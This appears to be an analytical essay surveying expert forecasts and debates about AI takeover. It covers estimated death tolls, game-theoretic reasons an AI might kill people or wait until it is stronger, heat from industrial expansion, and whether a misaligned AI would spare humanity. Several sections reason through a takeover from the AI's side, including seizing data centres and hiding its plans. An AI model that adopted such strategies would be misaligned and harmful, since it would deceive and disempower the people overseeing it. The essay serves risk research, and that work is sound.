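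A forecast can depend more on which outcome is asked about than on which experts are asked. The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Its median forecast for a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2050 was 5%, even assuming rapid progress.

The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have "catastrophic" results within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. In that survey, a financial loss above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

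Survey estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the answer format. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When people were asked for a one-in-X chance instead, the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The respondents were college graduates, not specialists, but the result is a reason to distrust small differences between surveys that use different wording.

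### The estimates compared

A blank cell means the forecaster or survey gave no figure. Figures marked "derived" follow from the published numbers under the assumptions explained above. Survey figures are medians.

| Forecaster or survey | Time limit | Takeover | Many deaths | Extinction | Other or combined outcome | Death given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | Ten years after powerful AI, for deaths and damage | 22% | 20% that most people die | | 46% future irreversibly damaged | Most people die in about half (derived) |
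| Reply to Christiano's 2023 list | | 24% | | 15–20% | 31% doom | Everyone dies in at most about half (derived) |
| Wildeford, 2023 | End of 2100 | 10% (derived) | | 1% from rogue AI | | Everyone dies in 10% (derived) |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 300 years after takeover, for extinction | | | | | 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | | | | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence | | Extinction near certain (derived) |
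| Commenter on Yudkowsky's arguments | | 95% if superintelligence comes soon | | | | Everyone dies in 10–30% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | Ten years | 35% | | | | Mostly agrees with Greenblatt |
| Alexander, 2026 | | | | 20% that AIs want it and people can't stop them | 44% extinction or curtailed potential (derived) | Everyone dies in 45–100% (derived) |
| Levin, 2026 | | | 8% that 1–99% of people die | 29%, including a tiny remnant | | 89% of people die on average |
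| Buterin | 2050, for extinction | | | At least 9% | 12% doom | |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Ten years | | | Over 10% | | |
| Hinton, reported September 2026 | | | | 10–20% | | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | None or 100 years | | | | 5–10% extinction or severe disempowerment | |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 2100 | | | | 25% extinction or permanent disempowerment | |
| Forum polls, December 2025 | | | 15% given AGI | | 15% disempowerment without mass death; 15% doom | |
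| Tournament experts, 2022 | 2100 | | 12% that over 10% of people die | 3% | | |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | | 2.1% that over 10% of people die | 0.38% | | |
| Forecasting Research Institute expert panel, 2026 | 2100 | | 10% that over 10% of people die, if progress is rapid | | | |

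## How many people might die while AIs take power

The number of people killed while AIs gain and secure power could be close to zero or most of humanity. It depends mainly on how strong the AIs are compared with the people resisting them, and on whether the AIs can wait without hurting their chances of success.

### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano wrote that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. The AI might carry out threats it had made to get people to back down, or it might have no other way to make sure they were harmless. He thought a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing from this, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources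 on security.

Greenblatt agrees in the Redwood Research notes that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people. He guesses that killing during a takeover would claim about a quarter of humanity on average, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction. One reader of the notes called such killing by far the most plausible path to near-total extinction. The reader argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to worry about missile launches, sabotage and competing AIs, and that mass killing would make the rest of its plan much more predictable.

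Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies a standard model from research on the causes of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of the pot. Each side can expect to get 40% of the pot by fighting (0.50 × 0.80). Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the AI between 40% and 60%.

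No peaceful split can satisfy both sides if they disagree enough about who would win a war. For example, if war would destroy 20% of what they are dividing, an AI that puts its chance of winning at 80% expects to get 64% of the original total by fighting, and people who put theirs at 60% expect 48%. A peaceful split would have to give them at least 112% between them. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has ever fought such a war, and both sides have reasons to bluff.

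A deal can also fail because the AI is growing stronger. If its chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% within a year, it could soon expect 72% of the pot from fighting, so people have little reason to trust its promise to respect an even split. They might attack while their odds are still even, and an AI that foresees this might attack first. Such a war could be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians to protect their own, but AIs may have none to protect.

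Goldstein confines this argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less from a war as the gap widens, and eventually almost nothing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as the gap widens. In the model, people have leverage if the AI needs what they supply or if they can seriously damage it, and Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage fade as AI improves. A peaceful agreement could then leave people worse off than they were before AI existed. But Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's opposing argument that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. If people can no longer damage the AI, they have less bargaining power, but the AI also has no motive to kill them in self-defence.

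### Why an AI might wait

A weak AI could wait until it is stronger before fighting. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Greenblatt cites as an example, AIs gain influence step by step and kill people only at the end. He argues that by then the killing made almost no difference to their chances of taking over. Killing people earlier would have made the outcome less certain and provoked a stronger response, and the AIs could keep building up power without it. He also questions how much an AI would gain from each further death, since killing 90% of people might give it only slightly better odds than killing 30%.

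Mass killing also threatens an AI's survival as long as it depends on humans to run power stations and make chips. Greenblatt adds that sparing people might help it keep human allies during a transition. Mass killing is therefore most useful to an AI after robots can replace human workers but before the AI is so strong that human resistance hardly matters.

AIs might take weeks or years to gain power. The reader who expected mass killing thought an AI would spare people only if it became overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, and pointed out that Greenblatt considers such jumps unlikely. A slower rise leaves an AI vulnerable for longer. It also gives the AI more chances to gain control without violence, but only if people don't discover its plans and no competitor overtakes it first. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has much less reason to wait.

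These arguments also assume that the AI would weigh its options well, which Levin doubts in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. He says that when current AI systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. If more powerful systems fail in the same way, some might kill people even when doing so would badly damage their own interests and put them at great risk. It would then be less reassuring that violence is a poor strategy.

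### The comparison with coups

Coups show that a small group can take over a country without killing much of its population. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved any deaths. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Greenblatt thinks that keeping a coup bloodless is often the best strategy and that the same reasoning applies to AI.

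Several of Greenblatt's readers objected that a coup leader wants people to rule over, whereas an AI with robots does not need subjects. He replied that governments living off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens either. Another reader answered that those governments still need foreign buyers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that ran its own mines and factories would not need those buyers.

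The objection weakens the comparison but doesn't refute it. Dictators' need for subjects and customers helps explain why they don't exterminate the population after they win, but not why killing civilians would help anyone win. A coup usually succeeds by controlling a few important people and places before others can organise, and an AI could do the same. Greenblatt concedes that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a coup plotter, since an AI may regard the whole population as a possible threat.

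De Bruin's results also suggest when a takeover would turn violent. Coups against military rulers were less deadly than coups against civilian dictators. She thinks this is partly because military rulers are better at judging whether a coup will succeed, and partly because they have better prospects after losing power, and so less reason to do whatever it takes to keep it. Neither condition is likely to hold in an AI takeover. People would struggle to judge an AI's strength, for the reasons Goldstein gives, and if they expected defeat to mean extinction, they would have nothing to lose by fighting.

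Foreign conquest may resemble an AI takeover more closely than a coup does, because the conqueror comes from outside the society. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) uses the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. Including the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting would still keep the toll well below 0.1% of the population. Far more people died after the surrender, among them over 100,000 Dutch Jews whom the occupiers murdered. A low death toll during a seizure of power is therefore weak evidence that few people will die under the new rulers.

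### Could survivors build a rival AI?

Soares offers a reason for an AI to kill people even after it has won. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real threat to the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against an unknown rival, or monitoring people closely enough to stop every attempt to build one, since clever people would be trying to defeat the monitoring.

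Carl Shulman, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for many years, replied that monitoring people would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent police to every living person, and running them would take little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. The total would be far below a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources. The police would use the same secure machines the AI had already built for everything else, and could also look after the humans' habitat.

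A rough calculation supports him in the long run. If the police assigned to each person used 300 watts, about three times what a human body uses, guarding eight billion people would take 2.4 trillion watts. That is less than one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's output, a negligible amount for an AI that had captured most of the Sun's energy. But it is also about two-thirds of the electricity the world generates today, so guarding everyone would be a huge project for an AI that had only just taken power.

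An AI that had taken power might have an easier way to stop people from building another superintelligence. Building one takes large numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so the AI could seize or destroy the data centres without guarding every person. Some danger would remain, because people might hide equipment or find ways to manage with less. Soares's argument therefore seems strongest for a short period, when the AI has defeated its main opponents but cannot yet keep track of the survivors or their computers.

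Shulman's reply shows that, once the AI was secure, the threat of a rival would not outweigh even a weak reason to let people live, but it does not provide such a reason. An AI that cared nothing about people and gained nothing by sparing them might prefer killing them to spending even trivial resources on police.

### Failed attempts

AIs may try and fail to take over several times before one manages it, and the failures could be deadly. A commenter on Soares's essay thought that the first AI to try to eradicate humanity might well be too weak to succeed. In that case, in many of the scenarios where humanity faces an all-powerful AI, it would already have narrowly survived an earlier attempt.

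Greenblatt argues that the number of rogue AIs matters because, even if mass killing would be a bad strategy for most of them, one might be in an unusual position where it looked worthwhile. If each of 20 rogue AIs independently had a 5% chance of being in such a position, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. AIs built by the same company would probably behave alike, which makes independence unlikely, but the risk still grows with the number of different systems and situations.

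An AI that tries and fails to take over might kill many people because it misjudged its strength or used violence to cover its escape. Some measures that could not permanently prevent a takeover might still reduce these deaths. For example, better defences against pandemics would save lives in a failed attempt, even if a stronger AI later took over without causing a pandemic.

### Killing most people and killing everyone

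Most of the advantage an AI could gain by killing people would come long before the last person died. Once armies, governments and laboratories stopped working, scattered survivors would be little threat to it and would be the hardest people to reach.

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined how difficult it would be for AI to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, summarised it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. The team then examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try.

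"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a RAND report by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but can't be ruled out. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Pathogens or extreme heating of the planet might kill everyone, but neither would do so by accident. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

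According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and could keep operating after human society collapsed. These are demanding requirements for an AI that people could still resist. After a takeover, however, the AI would already control the physical systems and would have much less need to deceive anyone. If it could also maintain its own machines, the only missing requirement would be the aim of causing extinction. The Observatory similarly criticizes RAND's approach, arguing that an AI that had secured control could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people.

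Levin forecasts that a takeover would kill either very few people or almost everyone. This is partly because he expects people facing death to resist desperately, and either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. An AI's power to kill could also grow far beyond what it needed, much as nuclear arsenals grew within a few decades of Hiroshima.

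This is a good argument against expecting the death toll to stop at half of humanity. It is a weaker argument for extinction, because defeated people can surrender, and an AI able to kill everyone many times over would have little to fear from those who did. Another commenter on Soares's essay gave a revised estimate of about a 40% chance that a takeover would kill more than half of humanity, and about a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%. On those figures, about half of the takeovers that kill more than half of humanity would leave at least 80 million people alive.

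## What industrial growth would do to people, and what sparing them would cost

An AI that had taken over the world and was indifferent to people would probably kill them through industrial expansion. More energy and machines would help it achieve almost any aim, and it would have no reason to stop building before Earth became unlivable.

This argument assumes that the AI would want to expand. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that a company whose AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody would consider that a failure and build another. The second is that if training gave an AI a hundred odd desires, at least one of them could probably always be satisfied further with a little more energy.

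A reader pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, often gave away points late in games it was sure to win, because its developers had trained it to win by any margin. An AI with aims it could fully satisfy might also stop expanding. But Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes that if several AIs hold power, growth will be fast even if only some of them want it to be, unless the others agree on limits or fight them.

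### Why heat would probably come first

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how this would warm a planet whose industry kept growing. Human industry now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts of warming from the greenhouse gases people have added. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the warming is

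ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the temperature without industry (about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects (about 0.3).

By this formula, 10 °C of warming takes about 35 watts of waste heat per square metre, nearly 900 times today's level. Raising the average temperature to the boiling point of water takes about 11,000 times today's level. Less heat than that would threaten the oceans, because the formula leaves out the extra water vapour in hot air, which traps more heat.

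Balbi and Lingam expect a planet like Earth to become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by 1% a year. AI-run industry could grow much faster. If its energy use started at today's level and doubled every year, it would warm the planet by 10 °C in about ten years and to the boiling point of water in under 14. If its energy use doubled every month, the planet would reach the boiling point in under 14 months.

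Solar panels on the ground would heat the planet less, because much of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. On Balbi and Lingam's figures, a perfectly black panel adds about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt of light it absorbs. The panels would have to cover a third of the planet, more than all its dry land, to cause 10 °C of warming, so people would lose their farms long before they noticed the heat.

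The AI could also burn living things for fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares estimated from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. If that holds for the whole planet, the biosphere contains over 200 years' worth of humanity's present energy use, which would be valuable to an AI with little industry, though the Sun puts out more than that in a thousandth of a second. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take energy from both, as long as the biosphere yielded more energy than harvesting it used.

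The Sun is by far the largest nearby source of energy and, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. An AI could collect its light with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors or solar panels orbiting the Sun. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to build one by taking Mercury apart. In this plan, each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, so the work would speed up and take 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four. IFLScience cites a slower estimate of 174 years. Unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, the biosphere would freeze once the swarm was finished.

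Dismantling Earth would probably come last. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules. That is over 300 billion years of humanity's present energy use but only about a week of the Sun's output, so dismantling Earth becomes practical once the AI has a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

Energy use would have to double about 44 times to grow from humanity's 20 trillion watts to the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If industry stayed on Earth, the planet would become dangerously hot after about ten doublings, long before a Dyson swarm could darken the sky. Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, also considered a ruined climate a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson swarm. The swarm could become a danger first if the AI moved its heavy industry into space early, because heat released there would not warm Earth.

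### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some people argue that superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. Earth's sunlight is certainly a very small part of the total. Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun to Earth. Earth's share is therefore

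πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or slightly less than half a billionth.

Keeping human bodies running takes far less energy than that. As Yudkowsky notes, a person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. This is about one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That figure covers only the energy in people's food, and growing the food takes more. If crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, they would need 80 trillion watts of sunlight, still less than a two-thousandth of what reaches Earth.

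The half-billionth figure is for a gap that follows Earth around the Sun, so collectors would have to move or tilt out of the way. A permanently empty ring would be simpler, but it would give up about 4 parts in 100,000 of the Sun's output, roughly 100,000 times as much. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the swarm would also give off waste heat as infrared radiation, which would overheat Earth if added to normal sunlight. The AI would have to direct the infrared away or shield the planet from it, though the reader thought this would still take very little of its resources.

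### Would a billionaire give you $77?

In his essay, Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault will not send someone $77 merely because he can afford it.

Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one estimate. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and not to a stranger who asks for $77.

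Another objection is that many people could ask Arnault for $77, whereas the AI has only one Earth to spare. Sending $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion, more than Arnault has. A critic of this objection imagined a future AI replying that all its predecessors would want an Earth too, and that some of them had done more to deserve one. That reply works only if the AI sees nothing special about people. Humans built the first AIs and already live on the planet, and some readers thought that people asking to keep what they have was more modest than asking for a gift.

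Yudkowsky was making a narrower argument than many of these objections suggest. He was replying to the claim that AIs would leave people alone simply because the Solar System is large, and he agreed that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. The analogy succeeds against that claim, because an AI would still need a reason to spare people, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. But it is not evidence that the AI would have no such reason. Christiano argued that when sparing people takes so little, even a tiny preference about whether they live or die would matter more to the AI than the resources it could gain by killing them.

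### Why delay costs more than sunlight

Sunlight is probably not the main thing an AI would give up by sparing people. One reader pointed out that an AI could eventually use the rest of the reachable universe, which would shrink Earth's share of its energy by a further factor of about 10²⁰. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. Leaving Earth its sunlight would lengthen those six hours by about ten microseconds, or by about a second if the AI left a whole ring empty.

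Protecting people while industry was still small could cause a much longer delay. If an AI's industry doubled every year, and keeping Earth livable meant starting with 10% less industry, it would run about 55 days behind for as long as it kept doubling. If it doubled every month, the delay would be less than five days.

Delay matters because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how quickly this happens. Something that left Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy currently within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of that region shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

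3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. The loss in a month is a twelfth of that, about one part in 66 billion.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.5 trillionths | 0.01 |
| One month | 15 trillionths | 0.3 |
| One year | 0.18 billionths | 3 to 4 |
| Ten years | 1.8 billionths | About 36 |
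| One million years | 0.02% | About 4 million |

Ord's figures agree with the rough guesses in the debate. Christiano thought that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by something closer to a month than a year, and that killing people would give it between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Greenblatt guessed that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its resources. By Ord's figures, the loss from a delay of either a month or a year falls within Christiano's range and below Greenblatt's limit.

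Ord's work supports the conversion from time to resources but doesn't estimate how long the delay would be. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt showed how he arrived at his guess, and Christiano said the answer depended heavily on how AI development sped up. He thought that people who expect extremely fast growth should put the delay at hours or days. Even if the guesses are far too low and the delay is ten years, the loss would be less than two billionths of the reachable universe.

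Ord found that delay reduces the number of galaxies the AI's spacecraft could reach by nearly the same proportion at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light, although at half the speed of light they could reach only an eighth as many as at the speed of light. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) also describes a boundary of this kind, and places most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a photograph of very distant galaxies, already beyond it. But Ord warns that these limits may not apply if the expansion of space does not keep accelerating.

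The calculation also assumes that the AI has no rival. In a race between AIs, an AI that delayed by a few days could lose a large part of what it would otherwise gain.

### Leaving Earth intact, building shelters or keeping uploads

An AI could spare people in several ways, but the ones that require giving up fewer resources would preserve much less of what people value. Leaving Earth intact would require giving up the most. The AI would have to limit the heat and pollution from its industry, let sunlight through, and never use the planet for raw material. Greenblatt thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. On Ord's figures, the AI would lose a billionth of its eventual resources by waiting about five and a half years.

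The AI would give up less by letting the oceans boil and the biosphere die while keeping people in shelters. It would then have to supply the air, water, food and cooling that people now get largely from nature. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI might be willing to pay a dollar to keep a person alive but still let them die because a place in an artificial habitat cost more.

The 800 GW needed to run eight billion human bodies is a negligible part of the Sun's output, but it is about 4% of the energy humanity uses today. An AI would have to build the shelters before the planet became too hot, when its industry was still small and delaying its growth would set it back the most.

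Shelters could also prevent extinction without preventing mass death. An AI that wanted the human species to continue, but did not care about each living person, could house a few thousand people and let billions die. Anyone who argues that sparing humanity would take few resources therefore needs to specify how many people the AI would save.

The option that takes the fewest resources is to scan people's brains and keep only the uploads. Greenblatt guesses that this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or less. The AI would lose a trillionth of its resources if it were delayed by about two days.

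Storing uploads could take very little material. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a record of the connections in one brain would take about 100 terabytes, and that a diamond with data written in two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. Records of eight billion brains would then fit in about 130 grams of diamond. Stored at the density of DNA, a more realistic medium, they would weigh about 7 kilograms. The AI would also have to scan everyone first, and running the uploads would take energy.

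Many people would regard this as being killed and copied. If most of them would still object after careful thought, scanning everyone by force would be mass death by Greenblatt's definition, however faithful the copies were. The trillionth is therefore enough to keep people alive only in the view of those who accept uploading as survival.

### A tiny fraction or a galaxy

Ord thinks the share lost matters more than the number of galaxies for most purposes. He made the same point in *The precipice* (2020), where he argued against rushing into space. A civilisation that waited a year would gain overall if the wait improved its chance of surviving until launch by more than one part in 5 billion. If an AI weighed its options the same way, a very weak preference for human survival would be enough to justify a month's delay.

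The loss is enormous in absolute terms. A year's delay loses three or four galaxies, and a month's delay loses about a third of one on average. Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so an AI that waited a month would give up between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion of them, or about two to 190 for every person alive. Whether an AI would accept that loss depends on whether it cares about the fraction lost or the absolute amount.

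## Whether an AI that takes over would care slightly about people

Since sparing humanity would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, even a very weak wish for people to live might save them. In 2023, Christiano and Soares debated whether an AI would have such a wish. Christiano thought the chance could easily be 50%. Soares thought an AI might well end up caring about something vaguely human, but doubted that it would care in a way that left people alive and well.

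### Kindness as a share of resources

Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. He measured it by the share of resources an agent would use to help them do so. He was interested only in tiny amounts, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species but not for a large sacrifice.

Kindness in this sense means caring about what people want, which is different from liking to have them around. Someone who cared only about how cows look might replace them with better cow-shaped objects. Christiano thinks humans also care a little about what cows want, and kill them only when that serves some other purpose. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Being nicer than Clippy*. The standard example of a misaligned AI wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. He points out that an agent that wanted only to fill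 it with pleasure would also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. A nice agent, in his sense, treats other beings' wish not to die as a reason in itself not to kill them.

Christiano estimated that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents, while a trillionth might be enough to keep people alive. Anyone confident that an AI would not spend even a trillionth on people must therefore expect it to be at least a million times less kind than humans.

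World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is about $100. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that most societies would spend far more than that on many aims, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

He also argued that neither evolution nor training would select strongly against so little kindness, because a mind that gives away a trillionth of what it has is hardly worse at anything else. Whether a mind has this kindness would then depend on accidental tendencies of the process that produced the mind. Messy preferences make such kindness more likely, because each separate preference is another chance for a kind one. If an AI had 1,000 preferences, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰,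 or about 63%.

That calculation treats the preferences as independent. If the same training process pushed them all in the same direction, they could all be unkind, and having 1,000 of them would help very little.

### What one kind species shows

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and one example may not seem enough to support a conclusion. Christiano replied that the opposing view has even less evidence behind it, since it is a guess about what minds in general are like. A single observation can also be strong evidence. For example, someone might think there is a 90% chance that only one mind in 1,000 is kind and a 10% chance that half of all minds are. If she then meets a randomly chosen mind and it is kind, she should become about 98% sure that half of all minds are kind.

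Her conclusion depends on the mind having been chosen at random, but people might have noticed a trait of their own and then asked whether other minds share it. Christiano agreed that this would be a mistake with art, since humans ask whether AIs will like art only because humans like it. But he thought humans would ask whether an AI would spare them even if they were not kind themselves, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know that.

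A more serious difficulty is that AIs may not come from the same population of minds as humans. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness resulted from many accidents. As Christiano summarised the argument, early humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. They lived mostly among allies, used empathy to predict each other, and developed religions that encouraged kindness. Christiano understood Yudkowsky to give evolved aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being kind and AIs almost none.

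Christiano thought the long list supported the opposite conclusion. If ten accidental causes each had a 50% chance of occurring, and any three were enough to produce some kindness, about 95% of species would be somewhat kind. If kindness required all ten, only one species in 1,024 would be. The argument depends on whether kindness requires all of the causes or only some of them, and Christiano saw no sign that it requires all. He could also list similar causes for AI, since developers train it to imitate humans and reward it for acting kindly towards them.

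Soares has described how the same pressures could produce something other than kindness in an AI. People may feel others' pain because they understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. An AI with a different architecture might predict pain perfectly without having anything like sympathy. It could also get the practical benefits of kindness by other means, such as keeping a reputation for honesty or making its reasoning easy for partners to check.

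This weakens the analogy with humans, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that AIs will be unkind, because training might often produce kindness even though an AI could succeed without it.

The objection Christiano found most persuasive was that evolution shaped human kindness when humans were less intelligent, and that they might have lost it if evolution had kept shaping them as they became smarter. Developers do keep training AIs as they become more capable. Christiano answered that further training would remove kindness only if kindness made an AI do worse in training. He accepted that an AI would stop being kind if it were trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. One commenter, who came to think the chance of aliens being kind was above 5%, still cited this objection as a reason to expect AIs not to be kind.

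### Is caring a little as hard as caring fully?

Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its aims, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky has compared this to a computer that runs an old disk operating system almost all the time and Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11, he says in the *Transcript* of a question session after his Bankless interview.

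Developers who knew how to give an AI a small amount of concern for people could probably give it a large amount, which is a good argument against a plan to give it only a small amount on purpose. But Christiano's argument is about kindness that arises unintentionally, as human kindness did through evolution.

The comparison with Windows 11 still matters if caring about people is equally intricate, because nobody would produce Windows 11 by accident. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that acquiring some human values is different from acquiring all of them at a low weight. They imagine an AI that shares every human value except a liking for novelty. It might make people relive the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this outcome, but it shows how one missing value could spoil a future that included all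 the others.

### Pseudokindness

Soares preferred the word "pseudokindness" for what Christiano had described, because "kindness" suggests more than a willingness to satisfy weak agents' preferences. He agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But he thought few of the many ways to satisfy preferences would be good for people.

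He doubted that even humans are pseudokind. He said he might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the $5 could instead help them develop into creatures that understood friendship, because his other values also influence what he would do for fish. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think that humans with enough power would edit nature to remove agonising parasites, and that an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to edit them too.

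*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* contains a list of ways in which an AI could care about "free people getting what they want" and still produce a bad future:

| What the AI does | What goes wrong | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants any wish within a fixed budget | Someone wishes for humanity's destruction | No |
| Separates people, then grants their wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | Mostly |
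| Satisfies every apparent preference on a small world | Spite and vengeance fill it with cruelty | Yes |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | People outgrow those values but can't escape them | Yes |
| Lets people change but steers how | They become what the AI prefers | Yes, unless the change amounts to death |
| Counts all animals as people | It builds a paradise for nematode worms | Unclear |
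| Uploads everyone and leaves them alone | The first to master the system becomes a permanent dictator | Only if uploads count |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations and expect that an AI would not care about people in any of these ways. Most of the cases leave people alive in some form, so the list is better evidence that a slightly caring AI could produce a terrible future than that it would kill everyone.

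In a related reply, Christiano said that if people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, the people would try something else. He imagined a member of a weak species predicting, before humans arrived, that they would insist on changes as bad as murder. He thought this prediction would be wrong, because people who respect others' preferences usually also respect their independence. Avoiding murder doesn't require working out what the creatures would want if they were much wiser.

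Soares was more worried about help that people would welcome at each step. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, he said, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. People who gain power before they gain wisdom could likewise end up in a future they would have rejected at the start. One commenter replied that a helper worried about this could leave the weaker species alone. Another thought the wish not to die was so simple that almost any interpretation of human preferences would include it.

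The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them, though he committed only to a chance of at least one in 1,000. This shift in his view matters less if, like Greenblatt, one counts drastic alteration without consent as death.

### Whether kindness would survive reflection

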